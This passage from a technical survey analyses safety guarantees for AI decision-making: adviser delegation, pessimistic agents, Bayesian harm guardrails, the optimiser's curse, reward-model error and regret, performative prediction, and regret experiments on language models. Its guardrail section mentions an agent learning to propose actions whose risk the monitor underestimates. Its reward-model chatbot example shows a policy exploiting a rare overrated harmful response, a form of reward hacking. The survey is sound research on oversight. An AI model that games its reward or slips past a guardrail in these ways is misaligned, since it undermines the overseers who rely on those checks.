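2. Before each action, check whether every remaining hypothesis allows that the adviser might take it. If so, take it. If not, delegate.
3. Update beliefs after each round, and drop any hypothesis whose probability falls too low.

The check works because the adviser never enters traps. An action that the adviser might take under every remaining hypothesis is therefore safe under all of them, including the true one if it is still on the list. Kosoy proves that, for a system that plans about $H$ rounds ahead, total regret grows like $H^{3/4}$ and the number of delegations like $H^{1/4}$. The system performs almost as well as the best possible policy, even if the adviser takes the best action only occasionally. By contrast, an agent in Plaut and colleagues' model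 aims only to match its mentor.

The constants in the bound are large. Suppose there are two actions, $\epsilon$ is 0.1, recoverable errors cause little loss, and the theorem's unspecified constant is one. With two hypotheses, the bound on average regret falls to 1% at a planning horizon of about 100 billion rounds. With ten hypotheses, this requires about 5.5 quadrillion rounds, because the required horizon grows with roughly the sixth power of the number of hypotheses.

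The argument breaks down when the adviser is only approximately safe, because the system checks only whether the adviser might take an action, not how often. If the adviser has a one-in-a-million chance of making a fatal mistake in some state, the fatal action counts as safe there, and a system that wrongly believes it is the best action can take it straight away. The adviser could also make a fatal mistake during a delegated round, but this risk is modest because there are few such rounds. Kosoy has suggested replacing the yes-or-no check with a limit on how far the system's behaviour may depart from the adviser's.

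Advisers may also be safe only when working alone. An adviser who would never build a reactor they don't understand could still press the wrong button on one that an AI system has partly built. As a remedy, Kosoy proposes a written record in which the adviser explains each complicated plan before acting on it and the AI system must do the same. She acknowledges that this is not enough to prevent manipulation, because the system could record only the arguments in favor of a plan.

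The basic theorem also does not help when a disaster is already approaching. If every delay carries some risk, an adviser meets the safety condition only by responding optimally, and then people hardly need the AI system. Kosoy has therefore proved a version in which the adviser may lose some value while the danger lasts. In one of her examples, the adviser searches at random for a long code that would remove the danger, and almost certainly fails. But the AI system finds the code with a probability that approaches one as the problem gets larger.

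All of these results assume that the true environment is among the hypotheses. If it is missing, the system can rule out every hypothesis that correctly predicts some trap, and the remaining ones may then all predict that it is safe. The real world is too complex to be on any list of hypotheses that a system could work through, so Kosoy and others have developed hypotheses that describe only part of the world, with the system assuming the worst about the rest.

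### Pessimistic agents

A system can also protect itself by giving weight to the most worrying of its plausible hypotheses. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, also from 2020, considers a set of likely world models and chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected reward across them. It may also defer to a mentor. They prove that if the agent is pessimistic enough and its models satisfy certain assumptions, then with high probability it never causes an event of a kind that has not happened before. It eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and it defers less and less often.

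As Plaut and colleagues note, reward guarantees of this type measure reward only from the agent's current situation onward, so they leave out the damage from earlier errors. Safety therefore depends on the result on unprecedented events, which in turn depends on the set of models. If no model in the set closely resembles the real world, the worst case the agent prepares for may be milder than reality. Developers can make the set larger, but an agent that takes every remote possibility seriously will hardly ever act without its mentor.

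### Bounding the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies the same caution to a separate guardrail that blocks an agent's proposed action if it might be too dangerous. The guardrail uses many theories of the world, each with a posterior probability (its probability given the evidence). Each theory also gives a probability that the action causes harm. Averaging these probabilities of harm is risky because the true theory may be outweighed by the others. Relying on the theory that gives the highest probability of harm is always safe if the true theory is on the list, but with enough theories, at least one will rate almost any action as dangerous.

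Their compromise is to consider only credible theories. Rank the theories by posterior probability, and keep a theory if its probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. Here is an example with three theories:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm | Kept if $\alpha=0.05$ | Kept if $\alpha=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
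| A | 0.90 | 0.001 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 0.08 | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 0.02 | 0.9 | No | Yes |

The average probability of harm is about 4%. The cautious estimate is the highest probability among the theories kept, which is 30% for $\alpha=0.05$ and 90% for $\alpha=0.01$.

Let $P^*$ be the prior probability of the true theory. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta P^*$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true theory stays on the list forever, so the cautious estimate is never below the real risk. The proof resembles the betting arguments about coherence. Imagine a share whose price is one divided by the posterior probability of the true theory. Under the true theory, this price doesn't rise on average, so nobody can expect to profit from holding the share. The chance that the price ever reaches $1/\delta$ times its starting value is therefore at most $\delta$, since otherwise buying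 at the start and selling at that point would be profitable on average.

This theorem does not require independent observations, and it holds at every moment. When observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, a less demanding method also works. It uses only the theory for which posterior probability times probability of harm is highest, but its bound holds only from some unknown time onwards.

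Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated agent that chose among ten options for up to 25 steps. The game ended in an explosion if a reward was too high, so the agent's goal conflicted with safety. With $\alpha$ close to 1, the guardrails rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. With $\alpha$ close to 0, they rejected almost everything, so explosions were rare but the agent got little reward. The 1,024 possible reward rules were equally likely at the start, so a guarantee with 95% confidence needs $\alpha$ below about 0.00005, which is at the overcautious end of the scale.

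The experiment also shows how risk accumulates across actions. One guardrail used the true theory to block every action with a risk above a fixed limit, but the agent still often died when that limit was 10%. An agent that takes a 10% risk at each of 25 steps has a 93% chance of dying. To keep the total risk below 1%, the limit for each step would have to be about 0.04%. A bound on the harm from each action is therefore useful only with a limit on how many risky actions the agent takes.

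Both versions require the true theory to have some prior probability. When it has none and the observations are independent, beliefs settle on the theories that predict the observations best overall, and these may be wrong about harm. Suppose one observation in 10,000 concerns a dangerous action with a true risk of 1%. Theory A puts that risk at 0.01% and is right about everything else. Theory B is right about the risk but assigns a 51% probability to an everyday event that happens half the time. Theory B's error affects every observation, so it reduces predictive accuracy about 55 times as much as theory A's error. After a million observations, theory A has practically all the posterior probability, and the guardrail underestimates the danger by a factor of 100.

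The guardrail also needs the posterior probabilities, which in practice a neural network would have to estimate. If its estimates are never too low by more than a factor of ten, developers can restore the guarantee by making $\alpha$ ten times smaller, but the guardrail will then block more harmless actions. No choice of $\alpha$ helps if the network gives the true theory a probability of zero. Bengio and colleagues list such errors among the open problems, and worry in particular that an agent might learn to propose the actions whose risk the network underestimates.

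## Theorems on optimisation: choosing by an approximately correct model

An agent that learns to propose actions whose risk a guardrail underestimates exploits errors in the guardrail's estimates. Even without such an agent, anyone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate will tend to pick one whose estimate is too high.

### The optimiser's curse

Suppose two options are both worth zero, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. Each estimate is right on average. But if the errors are independent, the higher of the two estimates is +1 three times out of four, so the chosen option appears to be worth 0.5 on average. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect and measured how it grows with the number of options. If $n$ options are equally good and the errors are independent draws from a standard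 normal distribution, the estimate of the chosen option is too high by an average of

$$n\int x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx,$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi$ the probability of a draw below $x$. Cook gives this integral for the expected maximum of $n$ draws. It comes to 0.56 for two options, 1.54 for 10 and 3.24 for 1,000, in units of the standard deviation of the errors.

The curse does not depend on the options being equal. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof for any set of unbiased estimates. Let $c$ be the chosen option and $b$ the truly best one, with true values $v$ and estimates $\tilde v$. Then

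$$\tilde v_c-v_c\;\ge\;\tilde v_c-v_b\;\ge\;\tilde v_b-v_b.$$

The first step holds because $b$ is at least as good as $c$, and the second because $c$ has the highest estimate. The right-hand side is zero on average, so the left-hand side is at least zero on average.

The effect weakens when the options differ a lot, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. In 2006 they put the average overestimate at 0.22 for three options worth −1, 0 and 1, but in 2007 they corrected it to 0.54 after finding a simulation error. Errors shared by all the estimates also do less damage, because they don't affect which option looks best.

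Overestimating the value of the chosen option does no harm when the decision maker must choose one of 1,000 equally good options. It can do harm when the decision maker also uses the estimate to decide whether to act at all. If all 1,000 options are worth −1 and doing nothing is worth 0, the option with the highest estimate appears to be worth 2.24 on average, and the decision maker will almost certainly act and lose 1.

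Using more evaluators makes the outcome worse if the most optimistic one wins. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) calculates that when ten bidders compete for an item worth the same to all of them, a bidder with a perfect estimate wins only if the other nine all guess too low, which happens about once in 500 contests. A company that bids for houses using a pricing model has a similar problem.

### Estimates that are right given the choice

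In the two-option example, the estimate for the first option is right on average over all occasions, but it is too high by an average of 0.5 on the occasions when the decision maker chooses that option. Decision calibration requires estimates to be unbiased on those occasions, which would make the curse disappear.

One way to get such estimates is to combine each raw estimate with a prior belief about how good options usually are. Suppose true values vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors have the same standard deviation. The highest of 1,000 estimates then averages 4.58, but half of the variation in the estimates is noise, so the option is worth 2.29 on average. Halving every estimate corrects for this. Each halved estimate is the option's expected value given all the estimates, so it stays correct whichever option the decision maker picks.

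If some estimates are noisier than others, this correction can also change which option is best. An estimate of 3 with an error variance of 4 shrinks to 0.6, while an estimate of 1.5 with an error variance of 0.25 shrinks only to 1.2, so the second option is the better choice.

Ben-Haim points out that the difficulty is where to get the prior. If the decision maker halves the estimates but the 1,000 options are equally good, the chosen option is still overrated by 1.62.

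In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured the curse in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round a model proposes four new versions, and the loop keeps the best one if it beats the current version on a small set of test questions. After the first round, most rewrites made the model worse. With 16 test questions, the final version scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on those questions than on questions held back from the loop. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

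A correction based on a prior from separate pilot runs was accurate on average but not in every setting. For changes accepted in the first round with 16 questions, it predicted an overestimate of 9.0 points, and the actual figure was 9.1. But it predicted 5.9 in one setting where the actual figure was 1.9, and 7.0 in another where it was 12.9. Stricter rules for accepting changes did not lead to better final versions. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias, although a single measurement of the gain was still off by about 6 points.

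Fresh data works here because the developer can run the chosen version and measure its results. Often this is impossible, because the records cover only the outcomes of past decisions, and a model has to predict the outcomes of new ones. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated the assignment of refugees to cities in a setting where no assignment could raise employment above its level under random assignment. The standard evaluation still reported gains of about 60%. They also prove that the false gains can be arbitrarily large even if the model is accurate, stable and well calibrated on past data, and even if a second model, trained on separate data, does the evaluation. Separate data gives the two models independent noise, but they can still share systematic errors that are small on past decisions and large on new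 ones.

An evaluation without a model uses only the cases in which the past decision matched the new policy. If past decisions were random, this gives an unbiased estimate, but it discards most of the data. If refugees were assigned at random to ten cities, about one in ten matches. For an agent that makes 20 choices in a row between two options, only about one record in a million matches on every choice.

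### Low error and high regret

Developers often train an AI system against a learned reward model, which means searching a huge number of possible behaviours for one with high estimated reward. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) study when a small error in the reward model guarantees a good result. They call it an error-regret mismatch when a reward model has low error on its training distribution but the policy optimised against it has high regret. Regret here is the policy's shortfall from the best possible policy, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies.

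Let $R$ be the true reward, $\hat R$ the learned one, and $D$ the distribution of situations and actions in the training data. Lukas Fluri sets out the definition in a summary of the paper. The distribution $D$ is safe for an error $\epsilon$ and a regret limit $L$ if every reward model with

$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\frac{|\hat R-R|}{\text{range of }R}\right]\le\epsilon$$

leads to an optimal policy with regret below $L$. A single reward model that breaks this rule makes $D$ unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce it.

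The first theorem is encouraging. If $D$ gives every action in every situation some probability, there is always an $\epsilon$ small enough to make it safe. It is sufficient that

$$\epsilon<\frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{\text{range of }J}{\text{range of }R}\cdot \min D\cdot L.$$

Here $J$ is a policy's expected total reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor applied to rewards for each step of delay, and $\min D$ is the probability of the rarest action in the training data. The permitted error can be at most $\sqrt2$ times this bound.

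The problem is $\min D$. Suppose a chatbot repeatedly receives the same dangerous request. It can refuse or answer in any of 999 styles, such as in different languages or, in an example from the paper, with an emoji replacing every space.

| Response | Share of training data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 90.01% | 1 | 1 |
| One harmful style | 0.01% | 0 | 2 |
| Each of 998 other harmful styles | 0.01% | 0 | 0 |

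The reward model is wrong about only one response, and its average error is 0.0002. But a policy that maximises the learned reward always gives that response, so its regret is 1, the highest possible value. Because the request never changes, the first two fractions in the formula reduce to $1/\sqrt2$. To keep regret below 0.5, the formula requires an error below 0.000035. A developer probably could not verify an error that small, because about 370 of the harmful styles would not appear in a sample of 10,000 training examples.

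The second result instead fixes $\epsilon$ first. If some policy has regret of at least $L$ and everything it does makes up less than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the training data, the data are unsafe, because a reward model can overrate that policy enormously with little increase in average error. When there are at least $1/\epsilon$ bad policies that have no behaviour in common, no training distribution is safe. With $\epsilon=0.01$, 100 harmful styles would be enough, and the chatbot has 999. However the developer divides up the data, at least one of these styles gets no more than about 0.1%.

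Fluri and colleagues also derive the exact conditions under which data are safe, but checking them requires knowing the true reward, which is what the developer is trying to learn.

These are worst-case results, and Fluri says that deep learning often does better. The optimiser's curse gives some idea of how much better. Suppose the learned reward for refusing is correct, and the learned rewards for the 999 harmful styles have independent normal errors. If those errors have a standard deviation of 0.35, the average training error is 0.028, and there is an 88% chance that at least one harmful style looks better than refusing. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the training error is 0.016 and the chance falls to about one in 3,500. So if errors are random, the chatbot can tolerate a training error hundreds of times larger than the theorem permits. A real reward model's errors may not be close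 to random, and people who write jailbreaks search for systematic ones.

### Staying close to a reference policy

In practice, developers usually penalise a policy for moving away from a reference policy, such as the model before this stage of training. With the standard penalty, the trained policy gives response $a$ with probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{\hat R(a)/\lambda},$$

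where $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. Part of the guarantee survives. If the data cover every action and the reference policy is not already optimal for the true reward minus the penalty, a small enough error ensures that the trained policy has lower regret than the reference policy.

The negative result also holds with the penalty. For any fixed error and penalty weight, data are unsafe if they contain too little of some worst-case policy. The chatbot example shows why, assuming its reference policy gives responses at the same rates as the training data. The table shows how high the learned reward for the harmful style must be before the trained chatbot answers in that style as often as it refuses.

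| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Learned reward needed | Average training error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.0002 |
| 1 | 10.1 | 0.0010 |

With the penalty, a higher learned reward is needed to cause the mistake, but the increase is proportional only to the logarithm of the response's rarity. If the style were ten times rarer, then at $\lambda=1$ the learned reward would have to be 12.4, and the training error would fall to 0.00012. Reward errors large enough to cause the mistake therefore still add the least to the training error when the response is rare.

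Such a mistake adds even less to the average error when the reward model is trained on human comparisons. Fluri and colleagues prove a version of the result for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward model only has to predict which of two responses people prefer. Only about one pair in 5,000 includes the harmful style, so even an infinite learned reward for it would add at most 0.0002 to the average error in the predicted choice probabilities. The theorem applies if every prompt has some bad response that the reference policy gives rarely enough. This is likely for a language model, because it has an enormous number of possible responses and gives almost all of them a tiny probability.

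### Forecasts that change what they forecast

So far, the model's estimates have not affected the true values. But a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. For example, a forecast that a road will be empty can send enough drivers there to fill it. *Performative Prediction* (2023) surveys the modern theory of this effect, in which deploying a model changes the distribution of the data it is then used on. The paper traces the concern to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that published economic forecasts would invalidate themselves.

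Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that an efficient algorithm can find a forecaster whose probabilities match the outcomes they cause, no matter how people react to the forecasts. Morgenstern was therefore too pessimistic about calibration. The algorithm relies on online calibration methods that work against any adversary, so they also work when outcomes depend on people's reactions to the forecasts.

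An almost perfectly calibrated forecaster can still be among the worst available. In Perdomo's example, the event happens with probability $p+0.01$ if the forecast probability $p$ is at most 0.5, and with probability $p-0.01$ otherwise. No single forecast is right, but a forecaster who alternates at random between 0.5 and a number just above it is almost perfectly calibrated. This forecaster's average squared error is 0.25, about the highest possible. A forecaster who always predicts 0 makes the event happen only 1% of the time and has an average squared error of 0.01.

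The calibrated forecaster is *performatively stable*, meaning that no alternative would have done better on the data that the calibrated forecasts produced. The forecaster who says 0 is *performatively optimal*, meaning that no alternative would do better on the data it would itself produce. This resembles the difference between ordinary regret and policy regret. Perdomo concludes that online calibration algorithms naturally lead to stability rather than optimality.

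Optimal forecasts aren't necessarily safe either. In the same example, always forecasting 1 also has a squared error of 0.01. If the event is a disease, this forecast leaves 99% of people ill and the other leaves 1% ill, but a reward based only on accuracy is the same for both.

### Accurate models that harm patients

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, study medical models that guide treatment. In their main example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare those who won't benefit. It builds a model of six-month survival from past records and decides to treat only patients with a good outlook. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook, but they are also the ones radiotherapy helps.

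Here is a version with numbers, for 500 patients of each kind and a rule that treats anyone with a forecast above 50%:

| Tumour | Forecast survival | Actual survival when all were treated | Treated under the new rule | Actual survival under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60% | Yes | 60% |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 40% | No | 20% |

Although the forecasts were perfectly calibrated on past data, the new rule causes 100 extra deaths within six months. The earlier theorem that bounds regret by calibration error does not apply here, because it assumes that the decision maker's action does not change the chance of the event.

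A common check on such models is discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counted as half. Here it rises from 0.60 to 0.71 after deployment, because untreated patients with a bad outlook now do even worse. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call such a model a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy. But if the hospital had treated nobody before deployment, discrimination could only have risen because the newly treated patients did better. Conversely, discrimination may fall after deployment when a model directs an effective treatment to high-risk patients, because the treatment saves them.

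A calibration check would have detected the error in this case, since the 40% forecast is now wrong by 20 points. But a failed check does not show whether the model harmed or helped patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on past data stays calibrated after deployment only if, for every group of patients, either the treatment did not change or the change had no effect on the outcome. A model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has therefore not changed the outcomes it forecasts. A regulator who requires calibration at both times would reject every model that improves survival by changing treatment.

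The theorem covers a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature, one treatment, and a past policy of treating everyone or no one. The paper's numerical experiments suggest that harmful self-fulfilling prophecies can occur without unusually strong treatment effects.

### What the remedies reduce

Let $V$ be the true value of a policy and $\hat V$ its estimated value. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $\hat\pi$ the one with the highest estimate, then

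$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\big[V(\pi^*)-\hat V(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\hat V(\hat\pi)-V(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The first bracket is how much the model underrates the best policy, and the second is how much it overrates the chosen one. For single decisions like the chatbot's, the second bracket is at most $c\,\epsilon$. Here $\epsilon$ is the average training error, and $c$ is the largest ratio between how often the chosen policy takes an action and how often that action appears in the data. The unpenalised chatbot has $c=10{,}000$ and $\epsilon=0.0002$, so the bound is 2, which equals the amount by which the model overrates the harmful style.

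**More data of the same kind** reduces $\epsilon$ but leaves $c$ unchanged.

**New data gathered under the new policy** lowers $c$ to 1 for that policy. The developer soon sees the harmful style and corrects its reward. But retraining produces another policy, which may use another overrated style. With random errors of standard deviation 0.35, about two of the 999 styles look better than refusing, so a few rounds would be enough. In the worst case it takes 999 rounds, and the system does some harm in each. Under the argument for online retraining, that harm is acceptable only when stakes are low.

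New data also doesn't help with the first bracket, because it contains no outcomes for actions the policy avoids. If the hospital retrains its model on the new records, the forecast for fast-growing tumours drops to 20%. The model is now perfectly calibrated, but the hospital still withholds the treatment that would help. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar problem with a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If a model excludes a group of patients from this treatment and the machine later improves, the hospital won't find out that the machine could now save them.

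*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. For the radiotherapy model, this would restore the 40% forecast, but the old records cannot show what the treatment does because they include no untreated patients. Comparing survival before and after deployment would reveal the drop, though something else might have changed at the same time. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly assigns caregivers to work with or without the model.

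**Limiting departure from known behaviour** reduces $c$. The standard penalty doesn't limit $c$ by itself, because a high enough learned reward can outweigh it. If the developer also restricts learned rewards to between 0 and 1, no response can become more than $e^{1/\lambda}$ times as likely as under the reference policy. With $\lambda=0.5$, that is a factor of 7.4. The chatbot's rate of harmful answers then falls from 10% to about 1.5%, even if the model gives one harmful style the maximum reward. But the limit also applies to excellent answers, so one that the reference policy gives once in 1,000 times can become at most 7.4 times as common. Small departures also multiply over long tasks. A policy that is at most 10% more likely than the reference to take each action can be almost 14,000 times as likely to carry out a particular sequence of 100 actions.

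**Conservative estimates** reduce the second bracket. If the developer subtracts from each estimate a margin at least as large as its error, the chosen policy's estimate never exceeds its true value. The first bracket remains and may grow, because the margin also lowers the best policy's estimate.

The margins have to hold for all options at once. A margin of two standard deviations is enough for about 98% of individual options, but the best-looking of 1,000 equally good options is still overrated by 1.24 standard deviations on average after the margin is subtracted. The margin must be about 4.3 standard deviations to cover all 1,000 with 99% probability. If a second model estimates the margins, the search will favour options whose margins are too small.

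*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) proposes a related compromise, which is to give up some of a policy's estimated value for a better chance that a test on separate data, without a model of the outcomes, will confirm the improvement. This makes it easier to detect when a predicted improvement isn't real, but the test works only if past decisions were partly random and matched the new policy in enough cases.

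## Experiments on language models: regret in games and incoherent odds

No theorem gives a regret bound for a deployed language model, so researchers have to measure its regret in experiments. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu et al., 2024) reports the first systematic measurements against changing and adversarial losses, mainly using GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

### Regret over a few hundred rounds

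In each round, the model received the past losses of every action as text and replied with a probability for each action. The prompt told the model to use this history but did not explain how or mention regret.

No finite experiment can confirm that average regret goes to zero in the long run, so Park and colleagues used two statistical tests. The first checks whether average regret fell in more than half of the rounds, by a margin too large to attribute to chance. The second fits a curve of the form $c\,t^{\beta}$ to total regret after $t$ rounds. A $\beta$ below 1 suggests that total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

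GPT-4 usually passed when the losses were random or followed a straight line or a wave, and its regret was sometimes lower than that of standard no-regret algorithms. Results were similar in most of the repeated games, which had two to four players. In the longest runs, GPT-4o played 500 rounds and saw only each action's total loss so far. On uniformly random losses, its total regret grew as the number of rounds raised to the power 0.85, compared with 0.60 for follow-the-regularised-leader, a family of algorithms that includes Hedge. If those rates continued, halving the average regret would take GPT-4o about 100 times as many rounds, and the algorithm about six times as many.

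Passing both tests is weak evidence of no regret. Suppose a learner's total regret after $t$ rounds is $0.3t+\sqrt t$. Its average regret falls in every round but always stays above 0.3. Over 500 rounds, the fitted exponent is about 0.85, the same as GPT-4o's.

### Sequences that defeated GPT-4

In one classic sequence of losses, two actions take turns losing, and after the first round the action with the smaller total loss so far always loses 10 in the next round. The sequence so defeats any learner that picks that action, but GPT-4 predicted the pattern and had low regret.

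Park and colleagues then made the pattern noisier. In round $t$, one action loses a random amount between 9 and 10 and the other loses the smaller of $25/t$ and 10, and the actions swap roles every round. Choosing by coin flip has almost no regret here, while a learner that picks whichever action lost less in the previous round soon picks the worse action every time.

In a second sequence, the adversary sees the model's probabilities, then assigns a loss of 10 to the more likely action and 0 to the other. A model that puts 70% on the more likely action each round loses 7 per round on average. The better fixed action loses at most 5 per round on average, so regret grows by at least 2 per round. Hedge limits its regret by keeping its probabilities close to even.

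On both sequences, neither test could reject the hypothesis that the regret of GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo grew in proportion to the number of rounds. This doesn't prove linear growth, but the tests provided no evidence of slower growth, which a safety argument needs.

The paper also offers an explanation for the good results. Under certain assumptions, a model that learns from text by people who had noisy information and chose well will act like follow-the-perturbed-leader, a no-regret algorithm that adds random noise to each action's running total before picking the best action. A fitted version of the theory predicted GPT-4's behaviour well on the sequences where its regret grew slowly, but not on the two where GPT-4 failed. The theory therefore gives no assurance for the adversarial cases, where a guarantee would be most useful.

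### What newer models have been tested on

Studies of newer models have mostly measured other things. According to *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026), frontier models beat rock-paper-scissors bots more often than people do. This shows that the models are good at predicting a patterned opponent, but they may have patterns of their own. Playing each move with probability one third guarantees an average result of zero against any opponent. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) presents a prompt that makes a model's choices match the intended probabilities more closely, which protected it against ten strong bots that could see the full history of play.

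However, *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) reports that frontier models from several providers still struggle with simple two-player games that have no chance or hidden information, regardless of how the game is presented.

A model's regret also depends on how its history is presented. On one of the 2024 sequences, GPT-4 had negative regret when it saw every past loss, but much higher regret than the standard algorithms when it saw only totals. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) studies this effect in repeated routing games, where an agent's history can list payoffs or regrets, and its own actions or everyone's. A regret measurement therefore applies to a model together with its prompt, and a developer who shortens the history to save money may lose the low regret that was measured.

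None of these studies repeats the two sequences on which GPT-4 failed. Current models may well predict the noisy alternation. Better prediction would not help on the adaptive sequence, because the losses depend on the model's own answer. A stronger model would still have to keep its probabilities nearly even.

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) proves that agents who learn their opponents' strategies and respond well to a strategy sampled from their beliefs eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium. The theorem requires each agent to give some prior probability to how the others really play. It doesn't cover games like rock-paper-scissors, where safety depends on randomising, or attackers who don't reason in the way it assumes. Kang tested the idea with copies of one model, Qwen 3.5-27B, playing each other.

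### Training on regret

Developers could also train a model to have low regret. Park and colleagues propose a *regret loss*, which is the model's regret on the worst possible sequence of losses:

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\max_{\ell_1,\dots,\ell_T}\text{Regret}_\theta(\ell_1,\dots,\ell_T),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Nobody can search all sequences, so in practice the training samples batches of them and gives more weight to those with high regret. This approaches the true worst case only as the batches and the extra weight grow without limit. Small transformers trained this way did about as well as follow-the-regularised-leader on the two sequences that defeated GPT-4. In randomly generated repeated games, however, GPT-4 still had lower regret than they did.

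The proofs cover much smaller models. Park and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model*, study a single layer of linear attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines earlier parts of its input. They show that one setting of its parameters makes the model choose actions with probabilities proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-k\sum_{s<t}\ell_s\Big),$$

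which is Hedge with learning rate $k$. For some $k$ of order $1/\sqrt T$, apart from logarithms, this setting is a stationary point of the training loss, meaning that tiny changes to the parameters make no difference to first order. Training could come to rest there, but the theorem doesn't show that it will, or that no other setting is better.

Such a model could still be manipulated even if its ordinary regret were low, so Park and Ozdaglar add a version for swap regret. It follows Blum and Mansour's 2007 method, which runs one no-regret algorithm per action. The model has one attention unit for each action and a final step that combines the units' outputs into one set of probabilities. It also has a stationary point, at which it reproduces Blum and Mansour's algorithm.

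With three actions, the first model has 15 adjustable parameters and the second has 117. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, has about 120 billion. The theorems also assume that the training losses are independent Gaussian draws and that the model receives the loss of every action.

The experiments used three actions and 20 rounds. Starting from random parameters, the first model learned probabilities close to Hedge's, with an average of 2.7% of the probability on different actions. Pairs of swap-regret models then played a weighted version of rock-paper-scissors. The most a player could gain by replacing one action with another was 0.063 per round, compared with 0.062 for the classical algorithm and 0.111 for players who choose all three moves equally often. This result required multiplying the learned rate by three, because the losses in training were on a different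 scale. Without that correction, the gain was 0.097.

Park, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents*, use a more practical method for real language models. They have a model attempt a task several times, train it on the attempts with the lowest regret, including its written reasoning, and repeat the process over several rounds. This improved decisions in models from Phi-3.5-mini to GPT-4o mini, including on tasks with different lengths and numbers of actions. An attempt can have low regret because the model happened to choose the best action at the start and never tried another, so training on it risks teaching the model not to explore. The paper reports that the balance between exploring and exploiting improved overall. The evidence is again experimental, because the accompanying theorem covers only a single-layer model.

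### Odds from fifteen models

Measuring regret requires a record of outcomes, but coherence can be tested from a model's answers alone. Andrews and Sarkar tested it with forecasts of stock returns. They drew 50 trading dates from August to December 2025 and two stocks for each date, making 100 stock-days. A model saw a stock's previous 60 daily returns and had to forecast the next one. They divided the possible returns into four ranges (large drop, small drop, small rise and large rise), which combine into 14 events, such as "a small rise" or "any drop". The model gave odds for each event in a separate session, as if each question came from a different user. For each set of 14 answers, they computed the largest profit a bettor could guarantee at those odds.

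GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the 15 models, with an average guaranteed profit of 0.0021 per dollar staked. The profit was at least 0.01 on six of the 100 stock-days. Rounding could explain at most 0.00005. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with an average of 0.1994, about 95 times as much.

The guaranteed profit equals the distance to the nearest coherent odds, and the true probabilities are coherent. So whatever the true probabilities were, Mistral Small 3.2's worst answer for a stock-day was off by at least 20 percentage points on average. This lower bound is useful because it can be calculated before any outcome is known, but it doesn't show which answer is wrong or how large the error could be.

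Accuracy varied much less than coherence. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), ranged from 0.197 to 0.216, with lower scores being better. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The task probably explains much of the narrow range in accuracy. If the four ranges really have probabilities of 15%, 35%, 35% and 15%, even a forecaster who knows this scores 0.203 on average, so skill can make little difference to the score. The difference in variation between coherence and accuracy may be smaller on questions where knowledge helps.

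The remaining experiments used only GPT-OSS-120B. Questions that linked two stocks, such as whether both would rise, added 0.0024 to the guaranteed profit, more than doubling it. Part of such an increase comes from having more questions to bet on, but linked questions also produced more incoherence when the number of questions stayed the same.

Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect, in some cases raising incoherence about tenfold. The largest increases came from "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" and a gut feeling of 70% from someone who admitted to knowing little about forecasting. Even a mention of a phone battery at 70% had a measurable effect. Incoherence also rose when the prompt included relevant information, such as the company's name and a news headline.

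Asking all 14 questions in one session reduced incoherence almost to the level of rounding error. The model can evidently make its numbers consistent when they appear together. But a user who asks only one question gets no benefit unless the developer has the model work through related questions first.

### Consistency checks and accuracy

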